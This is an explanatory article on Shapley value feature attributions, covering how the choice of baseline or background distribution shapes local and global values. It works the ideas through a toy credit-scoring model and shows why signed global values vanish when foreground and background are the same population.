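# Global Shapley values and the choice of background distribution

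## What does a Shapley value measure, and how is a feature removed from a model?

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a number. A bank's model, for instance, might take an applicant's income, debts and employment record and return a credit score. Training fits the function's parameters to past cases. In the kinds of model now in widest use (large ensembles of decision trees and deep neural networks), these parameters are too numerous and interdependent for anyone to tell from them how a particular feature affected a particular score. But an applicant may ask why the bank turned them down, and regulators increasingly want explanations too. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) cite the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation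 and the adverse action notices under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Feature attribution methods explain a prediction by giving each feature a number, such as how much of a score came from income and how much from debt. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. Many are additive, which means that the numbers sum to a set total. For most additive methods, that total is the prediction minus the prediction for some reference input, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For models of tabular data (data that fits in a spreadsheet), the usual choice is the Shapley value, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto standard.

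A feature's contribution is easiest to define in a linear model. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the natural contribution of feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. But Chen and colleagues point out that this expression assumes zero is the right value to compare with. Often it isn't; a person's height, for example, can't be zero. With another reference value $z_i$, the contribution becomes $\beta_i(x_i - z_i)$, so even in this simple case it depends on the comparison. In most models, the effect of one feature also depends on the others. If a steady job counts for more when the applicant has no debt, part of the score belongs to the two features jointly, and someone has to decide how to split it.

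### Sharing out a joint result

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to the splitting problem for cooperative games. A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $d$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$, which is any group of players who might take part. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. The problem is to decide how much of the full team's profit each employee should get.

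Shapley's rule goes like this. Put the employees in a random order and let them walk into an empty office one at a time. As each one arrives, note how much the profit rises; that is the employee's marginal contribution to the group already there. Do this for every possible order and take the average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols,

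$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{O}\Big[v\big(\mathrm{pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(\mathrm{pre}_i(O)\big)\Big],$$

where $O$ runs over the $d!$ orders and $\mathrm{pre}_i(O)$ is the set of players ahead of $i$ in that order. Many orders put the same people ahead of $i$, and grouping them gives the form that most papers print:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

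The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each coalition of one has 1/6, and the coalition of both other players has 1/3. The sums grow quickly with the number of players. Ten players make 1,024 coalitions and more than 3.6 million orders, so programs often sample orders at random.

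The usual argument for choosing this rule over others is that it has four properties, which Merrick and Taly (2019) summarise roughly as follows in *The Explanation Game*.

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the worth of the full team (game theorists set the worth of an empty office to zero).
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
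- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of the shares in those two.

No other way of dividing the worth of such a game has all four properties. The Shapley value averages over orders to satisfy symmetry. With a single fixed order, the shares would still add up, idle players would still get nothing, and linearity would still hold, but a player's share would depend on its position in the order. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) illustrates this with a model that multiplies three features, each equal to 1 in the case at hand and almost always 0 otherwise. Under a fixed order, the last feature gets practically all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

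### Running a model without one of its inputs

To apply the rule to a model, we treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Then $v(S)$ is the prediction the model would make with only the features in $S$ present. But a fitted model needs a value in each of its $d$ input slots, so we can't leave out a feature as we could an employee. We have to simulate its absence, which makes removing a feature more complicated than simply not giving the model access to it (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*).

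Covert and colleagues survey 26 explanation methods that remove features. Some set the absent features to zero or to a default such as gray pixels, and some blur part of an image. An older approach trains a separate model on every subset of the features and makes each prediction with the model trained on the features in the coalition. This is close to literal removal, but it requires $2^d$ models, and Covert and colleagues note that the predictions for smaller subsets no longer come from the model being explained. Other methods average the prediction over many substitute values for the absent features.

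The simplest substitute is a second input. Call the data point whose prediction needs accounting for the explained input, $x$, and choose one reference input, the baseline, $z$. Features in the coalition keep their values from $x$, and the rest take their values from $z$. The result is a composite input, which this notation writes as $(x_S, z_{\bar S})$, with $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. The game is then

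$$v(S) = f(x_S, z_{\bar S}).$$

The full coalition gives $x$ and the empty coalition gives $z$. Putting this $v$ into Shapley's formula yields the single-baseline local value $\phi_i(x,z)$, which is called local because it concerns one prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi call it Baseline Shapley.

The version with random orders is again the easier one to picture. Start at the baseline. Switch the features to their values in $x$, one at a time and in random order, and run the model after each switch. Credit each change in the output to the feature just switched, and average over the orders. Every such walk starts at $f(z)$ and ends at $f(x)$, so the changes along it must add up to the difference between the two, and therefore so must their averages:

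$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x,z) = f(x) - f(z).$$

This is the efficiency property for a model with a baseline. In the game-theory version $v(\emptyset)$ is zero; here it is $f(z)$, and subtracting it from every $v(S)$ leaves the marginal contributions unchanged. The local values divide up the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(z)$, not $f(x)$ itself, and they can be negative. A feature that has the same value in $x$ and $z$ gets exactly zero, however heavily the model depends on it, because switching it changes nothing.

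Chen and colleagues show that a baseline of all zeros, a common default, can mislead. They explain a small linear model's prediction for a man, using height, weight and gender as features. If 0 stands for male, gender gets an attribution of zero, and a reader would conclude that being male made no difference. If 1 stands for male, and the coefficients change so that the model still returns the same predictions, gender gets an attribution of −10 for the same man. Using the average of each feature as the baseline fixes this for linear models, although the average of a gender column is half male and half female, a value that occurs nowhere in the data.

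Composite inputs can also be odd. With an all-black baseline for an image, they mix real pixels with black ones, and with personal data they may combine one person's age with another's length of employment. This is one reason some researchers prefer to draw values for the absent features from their distribution given the present ones.

### SHAP and the uniqueness argument

In Sundararajan and Najmi's chronology, the use of Shapley values for models begins with work from 1980 that divided a linear regression's goodness of fit among its variables, and by 2009 other researchers were using the values to explain individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) spread the practice with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method and software they introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

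Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model that adds a constant and one term for each feature that is present. They showed that six existing methods have this form. They argued that, given a rule for what the model being explained predicts when features are absent, Shapley values are the only terms with certain desirable properties. One of these properties, "local accuracy", is the same as efficiency. Their definition fills in absent features by averaging over data, whereas Baseline Shapley uses a single $z$.

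The uniqueness theorem applies only once there is a rule for simulating a feature's absence. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem concerns the game $v$, while people want to explain the model $f$. Each way of simulating absence makes a different game out of the same model, and each game has its own unique Shapley values. They conclude that this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That may be slightly too strong, since within any one game the theorem still rules out other divisions that have the four properties. But the theorem doesn't determine which game to use, and Sarpong and Commey describe that choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

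Even with a fixed baseline, attribution methods can give different results. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with explained input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), where the difference to divide is 216. Switching $x_1$ from 0 to 5 raises the output by 125 if it is switched first and by 215 if it is switched last, so its Shapley value is the average, 170, which leaves 46 for $x_2$. Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features gradually and together from the baseline to the explained input, gives 180 and 36. Both methods satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity when these are stated as properties of $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore need extra conditions to single out Baseline Shapley. These include that changing a feature's units should not alter its attribution, and that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, that feature's attribution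 should not fall either.

### A loan score worked through

A toy credit model is small enough to do by hand. Let $a = 1$ if the applicant has a steady job and $b = 1$ if the applicant has no debt, with 0 otherwise, and let

$$f(a,b) = 2a + b + 2ab.$$

The last term is a bonus of 2 points for having both. An applicant with neither scores 0, one who is only free of debt scores 1, one with only a steady job scores 2, and one with both scores 5. We explain the score of the last applicant, $x = (1,1)$.

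The baseline is the applicant with neither, $z = (0,0)$. There are 5 points to account for and two orders in which to switch the features.

| Order | Inputs along the way | Scores | Change credited to a | Change credited to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | 0, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| b, then a | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 1, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | | 3 | 2 |

The steady job gets 3 and the absence of debt gets 2, which add up to 5 as they should. The bonus goes to whichever feature comes second, so averaging the two orders gives each feature half of it. Linearity gives the same values. The term $2a + b$ contributes 2 to the steady job and 1 to the absence of debt, and $2ab$ contributes 1 to each by symmetry.

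Simpler methods miscount the bonus. Adding each feature alone to the baseline gives 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, a total of 3, which omits the bonus. Removing each feature alone from the full input gives 4 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, a total of 7, which counts the bonus twice.

Suppose the baseline is instead a debt-free applicant without a steady job, $z = (0,1)$, who scores 1. Only $a$ differs between the two inputs, so in either order $a$ accounts for the whole difference of 4, and $b$ gets zero. If the baseline is an applicant with a steady job and debts, $z = (1,0)$, who scores 2, then $b$ gets all 3 points and $a$ gets zero.

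| Baseline z | f(z) | f(x) − f(z) | Local value of a | Local value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but depending on the baseline, the steady job is the larger influence, the only influence or no influence at all. None of these results is a mistake. Merrick and Taly interpret local values as contrastive explanations, and on that reading each row explains why this applicant scored 5 rather than the baseline's 0, 1 or 2. In the top row, the 2 bonus points are split evenly between the features. In the other rows, they go entirely to the feature the baseline lacks.

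All of these numbers describe only $f$. Switching $a$ from 0 to 1 changes only an entry in the model's input, so the calculation leaves out whether actually having a job would also help the applicant pay off debts.

With two yes-or-no features there are only four possible baselines, and one of them is $x$ itself, for which both local values are zero. A real lender has thousands of past applicants to choose from, and usually none is an obvious choice. Chen and colleagues report that it is therefore common to use a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

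## How are local values averaged into a global one?

With many baselines, the natural approach is to compute the local values against each one and average them. Suppose the lender compares the applicant who scored 5, $x = (1,1)$, with a background $B$ of applicants who all lack a steady job. A quarter of them have debts, $(0,0)$, and three quarters are debt-free, $(0,1)$. Against $(0,0)$, the steady job got 3 points and the absence of debt got 2. Against $(0,1)$, they got 4 and 0. The weighted averages are 3.75 and 0.5, which add up to 4.25, the applicant's score of 5 minus the background's mean score of 0.75.

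A single baseline also gives zero attribution to any feature whose value it shares with the explained input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed the effect with a neural network that classifies small photographs. Dark pixels got very little attribution against an all-black baseline, even where they seemed to matter, and a good deal more against 1,000 random training images. Chen, Lundberg and Lee judged by eye which pixels mattered, but a black pixel must get zero attribution against a black baseline because replacing it with the baseline value changes nothing.

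### Averaging the values or averaging the predictions

The usual definition puts the average somewhere else. It averages the model's predictions over the background, one coalition at a time, and then applies Shapley's formula once to the resulting game:

$$v_{x,B}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}\big[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\big].$$

This is marginal fill-in, often called interventional, in which all the absent features take their values from a single baseline drawn from $B$ without regard to $x$. Merrick and Taly proved that the two procedures give the same numbers. For a finite background in which baseline $z_j$ has weight $w_j$, the argument takes three steps.

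1. The background game is a weighted sum of single-baseline games, $v_{x,B}(S) = \sum_j w_j\, v_{x,z_j}(S)$, with the same weights for every coalition $S$.
2. A feature's marginal contribution to any coalition is therefore the same weighted sum of its marginal contributions in the single-baseline games.
3. Shapley's formula multiplies marginal contributions by fixed fractions and adds them up. Swapping the sum over coalitions with the sum over baselines gives

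$$\phi_i(x,B) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_i(x,z_j).$$

This is the linearity property applied to a particular set of games. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) reached the same result in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* by directly swapping the order of the sums.

The example of the applicant above provides a quick check. With no features present, the background game is worth 0.75. With only the job present, it is worth 4.25 (a quarter of 2 plus three quarters of 5). With only the absence of debt present, it is worth 1, and with both it is worth 5. So the job adds 3.5 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 3.75, as before.

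Step 1 requires the weights to be the same for every coalition. They aren't under conditional fill-in, which draws absent features from their distribution given the present ones. Once the applicant's debt status is present, only baselines with the same debt status count, so the weights change with $S$. Merrick and Taly exclude conditional fill-in from their formulation for a related reason: it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. With marginal fill-in, such a feature gets zero against every baseline and therefore zero on average, whatever the background.

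*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that marginal fill-in preserves the dependence among the absent features, because they all come from the same draw. Marginal fill-in breaks only the link between the absent features and the present ones.

### Why one average baseline won't do

Averaging the baselines first and computing the local values once, against the mean applicant, would take much less computation. This works for a linear model. The average of $\beta_i(x_i - z_i)$ over the baselines is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean in the background, and a single baseline at the mean gives the same value. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this expression as the SHAP value for linear models.

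For nonlinear models, replacing the baselines with their mean generally changes the result. With one feature, averaging the local values over the baselines gives $f(x)$ minus the mean of $f(z)$, while using the mean baseline gives $f(x)$ minus $f$ at the mean of $z$. For example, suppose $f(x) = x^2$, the baselines are −1 and 1, and the explained input is 0. The prediction is 0 at the explained input and 1 at both baselines, so the average local value is −1. The mean baseline is 0, the same as the explained input, so using it gives a value of 0.

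Interactions between features cause the same trouble. Suppose half of the loan applicants in the background are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$, and the lender again explains $x = (1,1)$. Averaging over the two baselines gives the job 1.5 and the absence of debt 1, a total of 2.5. The mean applicant has half a steady job and is half free of debt. Against that baseline the values are 1.75 and 1.25, a total of 3. The totals differ because the mean applicant scores 2, while the real ones score 2.5 on average. In this background, people who have a job are also free of debt and collect the bonus for having both, and averaging their features separately loses part of that bonus. (With the earlier background the shortcut happens to be exact, because nobody there has a steady job and the score is linear in debt status once the job is fixed.)

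Lundberg and Lee made this mistake in their original description of DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, which used the mean input as its only baseline. Their 2019 paper with Chen replaced this with an average of the attributions over multiple baselines.

Some SHAP users still take a milder form of this shortcut. They use the k-means algorithm to compress a large background into a few cluster centers, then weight each center by the size of its cluster. With a single cluster, this is the same as the mean baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that the compressed background defines a different game, with different Shapley values. A random subsample, by contrast, estimates the values for the full background, and its only error is sampling error.

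### Averaging over the explained inputs as well

So far there has been one explained input. To describe what a model does across many cases, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, also draw the explained input from a distribution, the foreground $F$. They define the global Shapley value of feature $i$ as

$$\Phi_i(f,F,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F,\; z\sim B}\big[\phi_i(x,z)\big],$$

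with $x$ and $z$ drawn independently. In practice, this means comparing every explained input with every baseline and averaging the results with their signs kept.

Laberge and colleagues credit the idea to *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020), and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) had already defined global values as averages of local ones. Both earlier papers take the explained inputs and the baselines from the same data, and both explain the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Their global values therefore sum to the model's accuracy minus the accuracy it would get if each label were matched with its prediction for a random other case. Using separate distributions $F$ and $B$ makes the definition more flexible. For example, $F$ could be this year's applicants and $B$ last year's, or $F$ could be the rejected applicants and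 $B$ the accepted ones.

The global value is a Shapley value in its own right. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses linearity to show that a weighted sum of Shapley values for different inputs is again the Shapley value of a game. Here the game is

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F,\; z\sim B}\big[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\big],$$

the mean prediction when the features in $S$ come from a random member of the foreground and the rest come from a random member of the background. Two features that contribute equally to every coalition in this game get the same global value, for instance, even if they contribute differently to individual predictions.

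Computing time depends mostly on the type of model, even though averaging over 1,000 explained inputs and 1,000 baselines involves a million pairs. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that exact global values can be computed in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles of regression trees. For neural networks with sigmoid units, they proved that even a local value against one baseline cannot be computed in polynomial time unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

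### The loan example, completed

Suppose half of the foreground applicants have a steady job and no debt, $(1,1)$, and the other half have a steady job and debts, $(1,0)$. The background is the same as at the start of the section, with a quarter at $(0,0)$ and three quarters at $(0,1)$.

The local values for $(1,1)$ are already known. The applicant $x = (1,0)$ scores 2. Against $(0,0)$, only the job differs, so the job gets 2 and debt status gets 0. Against $(0,1)$, which scores 1, both features differ. Switching the job first raises the score by 4, from 1 to 5, and then adding the debts lowers it by 3, to 2. Adding the debts first lowers the score by 1, to 0, and then switching the job raises it from 0 to 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 3 for the job and −2 for debt status.

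| Explained input x | Baseline z | Share of pairs | Local value of a | Local value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 3/8 | 4 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (0,0) | 1/8 | 2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | 3/8 | 3 | −2 |
| Global value | | | 3.25 | −0.5 |

The same numbers come from the single game $V$. Its worth is 0.75 with no features, 4.25 with the job alone, 0.5 with debt status alone and 3.5 with both. The job adds 3.5 if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, which averages to 3.25. Debt status adds −0.25 if it is added first and −0.75 if it is added second, which averages to −0.5.

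The value of −0.5 is negative even though being debt-free always raises the model's score. This is because only half of the foreground is debt-free, compared with three quarters of the background.

### What the global values add up to

For each pair, the local values sum to $f(x) - f(z)$. Averaging both sides over all pairs gives the sum rule:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Phi_i(f,F,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}[f(z)].$$

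In the example, the foreground's mean score is 3.5 and the background's is 0.75. The difference is 2.75, which is also 3.25 minus 0.5. So global Shapley values divide up the difference between two average predictions. This difference doesn't depend on how explained inputs are paired with baselines, although the individual shares can depend on it.

For a linear model, each feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its mean in $F$ and its mean in $B$. Even a feature with a large coefficient has a share of zero if its mean is the same in both.

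Something similar can happen whenever positive and negative local values cancel, as the 2 and the −2 in the table partly do. Merrick and Taly found a case with a single explained input, a forecast of 210 bike rentals for nine o'clock one evening. Averaged over the whole background, the hour of the day got 3 rentals and the temperature got 47. Yet the hour had the largest absolute attribution of the five features in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual baselines. When they grouped the baselines by the attributions they produced, the hour got 140 on average in a group with few predicted rentals and −247 in a group with many. They advise checking the spread of the local values before relying on their mean. A global value also averages over the foreground, where positive and negative values can cancel again. The usual bar chart of mean absolute Shapley values prevents this second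 cancellation by dropping the signs before averaging over the foreground.

### Mixing populations

The global value is an average, so it responds in a simple way when either population is a mixture. If a share $p$ of the foreground comes from $F_1$ and the rest from $F_2$, then

$$\Phi_i\big(f,\,pF_1+(1-p)F_2,\,B\big) = p\,\Phi_i(f,F_1,B) + (1-p)\,\Phi_i(f,F_2,B),$$

and the same holds for a mixed background with the foreground fixed. A lender who has computed the values for each region's applicants against a common background can get the national figures by weighting the regional ones, without running the model again.

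In the loan example, this makes it possible to write down every case at once. Keep a steady job for everyone in the foreground and for no one in the background, and let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of debt-free people in $F$ and $B$. Then

$$\Phi_a = 2 + p + q, \qquad \Phi_b = 2(p - q).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$, these give 3.25 and −0.5 again. The value of debt status is zero whenever the two groups have the same share of debt-free people, even though the model uses debt status for every applicant. The job's value rises with both shares, because the job adds the bonus more often when either group has more debt-free people.

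Mixing both populations at once is less simple. Suppose a bank has two branches, each with its own foreground and background, and pools them in equal parts. The pooled value is

$$\tfrac14\big[\Phi_i(f,F_1,B_1)+\Phi_i(f,F_1,B_2)+\Phi_i(f,F_2,B_1)+\Phi_i(f,F_2,B_2)\big].$$

Half of the comparisons are now between branches. A feature that hardly varies within either branch, such as the local cost of living, can get large local values in these comparisons, even though its values were close to zero in each branch's own analysis. These large values may partly or fully cancel in the signed average.

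Global values are also linear in the model. Begley and colleagues correct an unfair model by adding a second, trained function to its output. Because of linearity, the global values of the corrected model are the sum of the original model's values and the correction's, so a reader can see what the correction changed for each feature.

Because global values are linear in the background, a feature's global value for a fixed foreground is a weighted average of its values against the individual baselines. Changing the background therefore can't move it below the smallest of these values or above the largest. For the half-and-half foreground in the loan example, the job's value is 2.5 against $(0,0)$ and 3.5 against $(0,1)$, while debt status has values of 1 and −1. By reweighting these two kinds of baseline, the lender can set the job's value anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 and can make the value of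 debt status positive, negative or zero.

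## What does the global value say when foreground and background are the same population?

A lender often has only one population in mind and wants to know which features its model relies on across all its applicants. If it uses those applicants as both foreground and background, the two mean predictions are equal, so the global values add up to zero by the sum rule. Each value is also zero individually, so a feature that decides every prediction gets the same signed global value as one the model ignores.

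### Swapping the explained input and the baseline

This happens because exchanging $x$ and $z$ reverses the sign of every single-baseline local value. To see why, take one order of the features. Let $P$ be the features ahead of feature $i$ and $Q$ the features after it. When $i$'s turn comes, the features in $P$ already have their values from $x$ and those in $Q$ still have their values from $z$, so the credit to $i$ is

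$$f(x_P, x_i, z_Q) - f(x_P, z_i, z_Q).$$

Now exchange the roles, so that the walk starts at $x$ and ends at $z$, and reverse the order. The features in $Q$ come first, and by $i$'s turn they have switched to their values from $z$, while those in $P$ still have their values from $x$. The credit to $i$ is

$$f(x_P, z_i, z_Q) - f(x_P, x_i, z_Q).$$

These are the same two predictions, subtracted the other way round. Every order has exactly one reverse, so averaging over all orders gives

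$$\phi_i(z,x) = -\phi_i(x,z).$$

In the loan example, the applicant with a steady job and debts is $(1,0)$, and the baseline is $(0,1)$. Switching the job first gives scores of 1, 5 and 2 along the walk, so the job gets 4 and debt status gets −3. The return walk switches debt status first and passes through 2, 5 and 1, so debt status gets 3 and the job gets −4. Averaged over both orders, the local values for the job and debt status are 3 and −2 from baseline to applicant, and −3 and 2 from applicant to baseline.

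The proof assumes that each order has the same weight as its reverse. If the job always went first, it would get 4 in one direction and −2 in the other, which don't cancel. The proof therefore doesn't cover the method in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, which gives more weight to orders that put causes before their effects.

This symmetry is related to duality in game theory. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the dual of a game, in which a coalition's worth is what the full team would lose if the coalition left. In a given order, a player's contribution to the dual is the loss from removing that player after everyone ahead of it has left. Since the Shapley value weights all orders equally, a game and its dual have the same Shapley values. Swapping $x$ and $z$ turns the single-baseline game into its dual with the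 sign reversed, plus a constant that doesn't affect the Shapley values.

### Every signed value is zero

Suppose $x$ and $z$ are independent draws from the same distribution $F$. Exchanging their names doesn't change the average, but it does change the sign of every local value:

$$\Phi_i(f,F,F) = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(x,z)] = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(z,x)] = -\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(x,z)].$$

The only number equal to its own negative is zero.

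With real data, each feature's global value is exactly zero as long as the same rows serve as both foreground and background. For 1,000 applicants, each feature has a million local values, one for each pairing of a foreground applicant with a background applicant. Swapping the two applicants flips the sign of the local value, so the million values sum to zero. If the lender instead takes two separate random samples from the same population, the global values will be close to zero, and ranking features by the size of these values will mostly reflect sampling noise.

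Conditional fill-in also gives every feature a global value of zero, and the argument is shorter. For any set of features, the mean prediction given those features, averaged over the whole population, equals the overall mean prediction. Every coalition in the global game therefore has the same value, so no feature adds anything.

Marzouk and colleagues use the same distribution for foreground and background when they define their global value for random baselines. This makes the value zero for every feature of every model, which is easy to miss. Their proof that it can be computed quickly for tree ensembles is correct, but the computation is trivial. Their construction handles foreground and background in separate steps, so it should still work when the two distributions differ. Their results for a single fixed baseline are unaffected.

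The signed global value is therefore useful only for comparing two different populations, such as two social groups. Measuring importance within one population requires a different summary.

### Dropping the signs

The usual choice is the mean absolute Shapley value,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}[\phi_i(x,z)]\,\Big|.$$

By default, SHAP's *bar plot* measures a feature's global importance by its mean absolute SHAP value. The example in the documentation trains a model on 2,000 census records and uses the same records as both the background and the inputs to explain. If the plot averaged the signed values instead, every bar would be zero, or close to zero if the software subsampled the background.

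Suppose the lender's population contains the four kinds of applicant in equal numbers. The mean score is then 2, and the local values against this background are as follows.

| Applicant | Score | Local value of the job | Local value of debt status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| (0,1) | 1 | −1.75 | 0.75 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| (1,1) | 5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 |
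| Mean absolute value | | 1.5 | 1 |

The mean absolute values rank the job above debt status, but their total of 2.5 has no particular meaning. The efficiency property guarantees only that the total is at least the average distance between a prediction and the background mean, which is 1.5 here. The excess comes from local values that cancel out. For example, the applicant $(1,0)$ has an exactly average score because the local values are 1.25 and −1.25, but both count in full toward the mean absolute values.

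For a linear model, when the foreground and background are the same population, a feature's mean absolute Shapley value is the size of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. A feature with a large coefficient therefore gets a small global value if it barely varies in the population.

The bars also don't show direction. *φ-Table* (2025) proves that a feature can have a positive mean absolute value even when its slope is zero in the best straight-line fit to the predictions. This happens, for example, when a model predicts equally high risk for very low and very high blood pressure.

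*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) lists the mean squared value as the other common summary. When foreground and background match, the signed mean is zero, so the mean squared value is the variance of the feature's local values. These variances generally don't add up to the variance of the predictions either, because the local values of different features can be correlated. In the loan example, they total 3.375, while the scores have a variance of 3.5.

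### Which average comes first

The mean absolute value still averages over the background before it drops the signs, so local values against different baselines can cancel. Dropping the signs first, for every pair, gives a third quantity. The three always stand in the same relation:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\phi_i(x,z)]\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big|\mathbb{E}_z[\phi_i(x,z)]\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big|\phi_i(x,z)\big|.$$

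The choice between the last two can change the ranking. For example, a score might be the sum of a housing contribution, which is −1 or 1, each for half of the applicants, and an income contribution, which is −1.2, 0 or 1.2, each for a third. Because the model is additive, each feature's local value is the applicant's contribution minus the baseline's.

| Summary over one population | Housing | Income |
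|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs, signs kept | 0 | 0 |
| Average over baselines, then drop signs | 1 | 0.8 |
| Drop signs for every pair, then average | 1 | 1.07 |

Housing ranks above income in the usual bar chart, but below it if we take absolute values before averaging over the baselines. The difference comes from middle-income applicants. Their local value for income is 1.2 against poor baselines and −1.2 against rich ones, which averages to zero, so they add nothing to the income bar in the usual chart.

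Both orders are defensible. Averaging first keeps the local values that add up to the prediction's distance from the mean, and a middle income explains none of that distance. Dropping the signs first measures how much a feature matters in a comparison with a randomly chosen applicant. But the cancellation isn't rare when the background is a whole population. Hentschel (2026) points out in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that such a background can include baselines with predictions far above and far below the mean.

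In a bike-rental forecast that Merrick and Taly examined using real data, the hour of day dominated most single comparisons, but its contributions nearly canceled out when averaged. In a chart of mean absolute values, that evening would count as only 3 toward the hour's bar and 47 toward the temperature's.

Their remedy is to cluster the baselines by the attributions they produce and report the mean attribution for each group. Unlike compressing the background, this keeps every baseline in the calculation, and the average of the group means, weighted by group size, equals the overall mean.

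They also applied this to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained a surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person. Averaged over the whole background, education had an attribution of −0.01. The five clusters looked quite different:

| Share of baselines | Mean prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
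| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 |

More than half of the baselines closely resembled the person whose prediction was being explained, and comparing with them explained almost nothing. Education helped in one cluster of comparisons and hurt a great deal in another. However, each set of clusters applies to only one explained input, so a lender with thousands of applicants would have thousands of sets and would still need a way to summarize them.

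Cancellation can even hide a feature completely. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. The predictions clearly vary with the first feature, but its local value is zero at every point of the ring, so its mean absolute value is zero too. Composite inputs often fall off the ring, and the paper chooses the model's output there to make the averages zero.

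The single-baseline values can't all be zero in this example. If two points on the ring have the same value for the second feature but different predictions, the first feature gets the whole difference when one point is the baseline for the other. This attribution disappears only after averaging over the background.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this problem by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values. They proved that if a feature's local value is zero for every combination of feature values that shuffling can produce, that feature can be dropped from the model, and they extended the result to small values. However, the average then includes combinations of feature values that may not occur in any real applicant.

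### Changing what the features share out

Another approach keeps the signs but changes the payoff of the game, so that the shares add up to a quantity of interest. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes global sensitivity games, where the payoff is the variance of the predictions, from global risk games, where the payoff is the model's performance.

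In the sensitivity game, a coalition's value is the variance of the mean prediction given its features. The game's Shapley values, divided by the total variance, are known as Shapley effects. As Herin and colleagues explain, they are never negative and always sum to one, even when features are correlated. But a feature the model doesn't use can still get a sizeable share if it is correlated with one the model uses, a result known as "Shapley's joke".

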